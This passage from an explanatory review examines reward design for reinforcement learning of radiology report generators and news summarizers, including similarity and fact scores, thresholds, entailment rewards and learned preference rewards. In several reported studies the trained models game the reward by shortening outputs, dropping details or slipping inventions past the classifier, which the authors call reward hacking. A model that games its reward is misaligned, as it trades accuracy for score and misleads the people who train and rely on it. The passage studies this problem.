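If the reward is a weighted sum of similarity and factuality scores, high similarity can offset a factual error. In this invented example, report A is accurate but worded differently from the reference, while report B copies the reference closely but adds a false finding.

| Report | Similarity | Fact score | Average | Similarity, if fact score is at least 0.9 |
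|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.60 |
| B: one false finding | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.825 | 0 |

Report B scores 0.20 lower than report A on facts but 0.25 higher on similarity, so its average is higher and training would favor it. The fact score would need a weight above 0.56 to reverse this, and another pair of reports could require an even higher weight. Miura and colleagues' rule that a contradicted entity gets no credit doesn't prevent that outcome, because a higher BERTScore can make up for the lost credit.

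With the threshold, B gets zero reward however high its similarity score is. But the model learns nothing from a group in which every report fails, because all the rewards are zero. One solution is to give failing reports their fact score minus 1. B would then get −0.20 and a report with a fact score of 0.50 would get −0.50, so the model could still learn which is better. The model can still gain reward by accepting factual errors in exchange for higher similarity, as long as the errors are too small to bring the report below the threshold.

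A threshold also works only if the check behind it is accurate. If a trainer required a RadGraph score of 0.8, the false sentence with tuberculosis would pass and the true paraphrase would fail. CXR-BERT alone scores the paraphrase higher, at 0.99 to 0.86, but averaging it with RadGraph reverses the order, giving the paraphrase 0.745 and the false sentence 0.845.

### Radiology rewards in 2025 and 2026

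In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model, RadVLM, with GRPO on four different rewards, a comparison the earlier work lacked. One reward was RadCliQ, a weighted sum of BERTScore, BLEU, RadGraph and the similarity of CheXbert vectors, which earlier research had found to agree with radiologists better than its parts do. The GREEN score in the table comes from a language model that looks for clinically significant errors, and none of the four runs used it as a reward.

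| Reward | Finding F1 | Finding F1, all 14 findings weighted equally | RadGraph | GREEN | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 30.5 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| BERTScore | 56.5 | 35.1 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 206 |
| RadCliQ | 57.0 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 171 |
| GLEU (word overlap) | 56.0 | 35.1 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadGraph | 34.1 | 18.4 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 93 |

Adding clinical terms to BERTScore, as RadCliQ does, made little difference to the findings. It raised the ordinary F1 by half a point and lowered the equally weighted F1 by 1.7 points. A reward that only counts shared words did about as well as BERTScore or RadCliQ.

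With the fact reward alone, reports shrank to less than half their length, and finding F1 fell by 15 points. Gundersen and colleagues call this reward hacking. But the model also scored lower on RadGraph than the models trained on the other three rewards. They used a "complete" version of RadGraph as the reward and a "partial" version for evaluation. If "complete" means the strict matching of links, the result fits Delbrouck and colleagues' finding that the strictest version worked worst as a reward. In that case, a fact check can fail as a reward because it is too demanding, and a similarity term may help simply by giving credit to reports that are partly right.

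Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, put facts first and wording second:

r = F1(findings) + γ BLEU

In the first phase of training, γ is zero, so only the findings count. The second phase uses a small γ to improve the wording. The reward is still a sum, but it can work almost like a threshold because the F1 for a single report moves in large steps. If the reference has three findings and a report includes all three plus a false one, F1 drops from 1 to 0.857. With γ at 0.1, even a perfect BLEU score could not offset that drop. However, CheXbert only labels 14 findings as positive or negative, so this reward does not encourage naming the correct lung.

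GRPO gives every word in a report the same advantage, so Lu and colleagues also give more weight to words that influence CheXbert's decision, such as "effusion", than to stock phrases such as "there is". With a fifth of the training data, their system reached an F1 of 0.516 on MIMIC-CXR, the collection that Miura and colleagues used. The reward was the same kind of score, so this result is weaker evidence than a radiologist's judgment would be.

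Most of the recent systems use GRPO, but their rewards differ. *Beyond Language Optimization* (2026) describes a move toward rewards based on clinical facts, and warns that one score per report gives too little information about individual abnormalities. *EditGRPO* (2025) rewards clinical accuracy but points out that GREEN, which agrees better with human evaluations, is slow and compute-intensive to run during training. *Teaching AI Stepwise Diagnostic Reasoning with Report-Guided Chain-of-Thought Learning* (2025) still rewards word overlap, using a mixture of BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR and CIDEr.

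### Asking whether the source supports the summary

When the source is a text, a trainer can check the output against it and do without a reference. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, did this on XSum, the collection of one-sentence BBC summaries. An 11-billion-parameter classifier estimates the probability that the summary follows from the article. The total reward is

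r(y) = (1 − α) log P(entailment) + α log(p₀(y) / p(y))

where p₀ is the starting model, so the second term penalizes drift. The logarithm makes clear failures expensive. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, while a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, so this reward has something of a threshold's severity.

Three people judged each summary of 100 articles and answered yes or no to each question. They marked "no" for even a slight fault.

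| Summary | Supported by the article | Covers the main point | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |
| Next-word training | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Next-word training on supported references only | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

The entailment reward doubled the share of supported summaries, a far larger accuracy gain than people found in any experiment with a similarity reward. Removing unsupported references from the training data helped much less. The references scored lowest because they are the opening sentences of BBC articles, which often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. A similarity reward would teach a model trained on this collection to invent such details. ROUGE-L fell from 37.56 to 34.75 with α at 0.1, while all three human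 scores in the table rose.

The model achieved part of this by saying less, and its summaries shrank from 21.7 to 17.7 words. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases from the α = 0.2 run in which the classifier changed its verdict during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail such as a place, a time or the reason for an arrest. Raters evidently didn't mind these omissions, but they might matter to a reader who needed the detail. A model with 220 million parameters shortened its summaries much more, to half the length of the references.

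By majority vote, people still judged 39 of the 100 summaries from the best model to be unsupported, and 28 of these had a small invention such as a name, a number or a job title. One called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never gave his job. The classifier had labeled most of these errors as supported, so the reward could not penalize them. It labeled 94.7 percent of this model's summaries as supported, compared with 56.6 percent for people.

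### A reward learned from 2,500 rated summaries

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, asked people what a good summary is and trained a reward on the answers. Their data were human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Each article had one reference and four machine-written summaries. BERT turns the article and the summary into vectors, and a small network converts these into a reward r, without seeing the reference. For two summaries of one article, the predicted probability that people prefer a to b is

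P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

and the loss is −log P for the summary with the higher human rating. If that summary's reward is 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it is 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31.

On summaries held out from training, the learned reward had a rank correlation of 0.505 with the ratings, compared with 0.274 for ROUGE-L and 0.312 for the cosine between BERT vectors of the summary and the reference. The learned reward and the cosine used the same kind of BERT network, which Böhm and colleagues did not train further. As with antonyms, the vectors evidently contained information that cosine similarity did not capture, and training on the ratings enabled the small network to use it. Some of the gain may be specific to this data, because the same four systems wrote all the machine summaries and the network could have learned to recognize their styles.

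They then used the learned reward to train a summarizer that selects sentences and passes them to a separate network for rewording. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3. The average rating was 1.75 with ROUGE as the reward and 2.20 with the learned reward. The learned reward produced the better-rated summary for 75 percent of the articles, and ROUGE for 15 percent. Six of the ROUGE summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the learned-reward summaries. As with PrefBERT, the scorer trained on ratings of chat answers, training the reward on human ratings improved qualities that similarity to a reference covers poorly.

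### What a rating can leave out

The human ratings used to train Böhm and colleagues' reward covered fluency, redundancy and overall quality. Raters could consider accuracy when judging overall quality, but no question required them to. If raters miss a wrong name in a fluent summary, the reward learns to score such summaries highly.

One of their summaries has this kind of error. The article reports that the boxer Mayweather was late for a workout and that Pacquiao promised to be on time, but in the summary Mayweather makes the promise. The learned reward probably didn't cause the mistake, because it only influenced which sentences the system selected. The network that reworded them was trained with ordinary next-word prediction, so the experiment didn't test whether a reward learned from ratings can teach a model to write the right name.

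Roit and colleagues compared learning from preferences with checking facts. On summaries of Reddit posts, they tested a model that other researchers had trained on human preferences. Their classifier judged 94.6 percent of its summaries to be supported by the post, compared with 94.1 percent for their own model after next-word training and 99.4 percent after training with the entailment reward. The same classifier had supplied that reward, which favors the last figure. A separate check based on questions and answers showed a similar pattern, with scores of 74.2, 74.3 and 77.6 in the same order. The comparison is rough because the preference-trained model started from a different network and wrote longer summaries, but it gives no sign that learning from preferences made the summaries more accurate.
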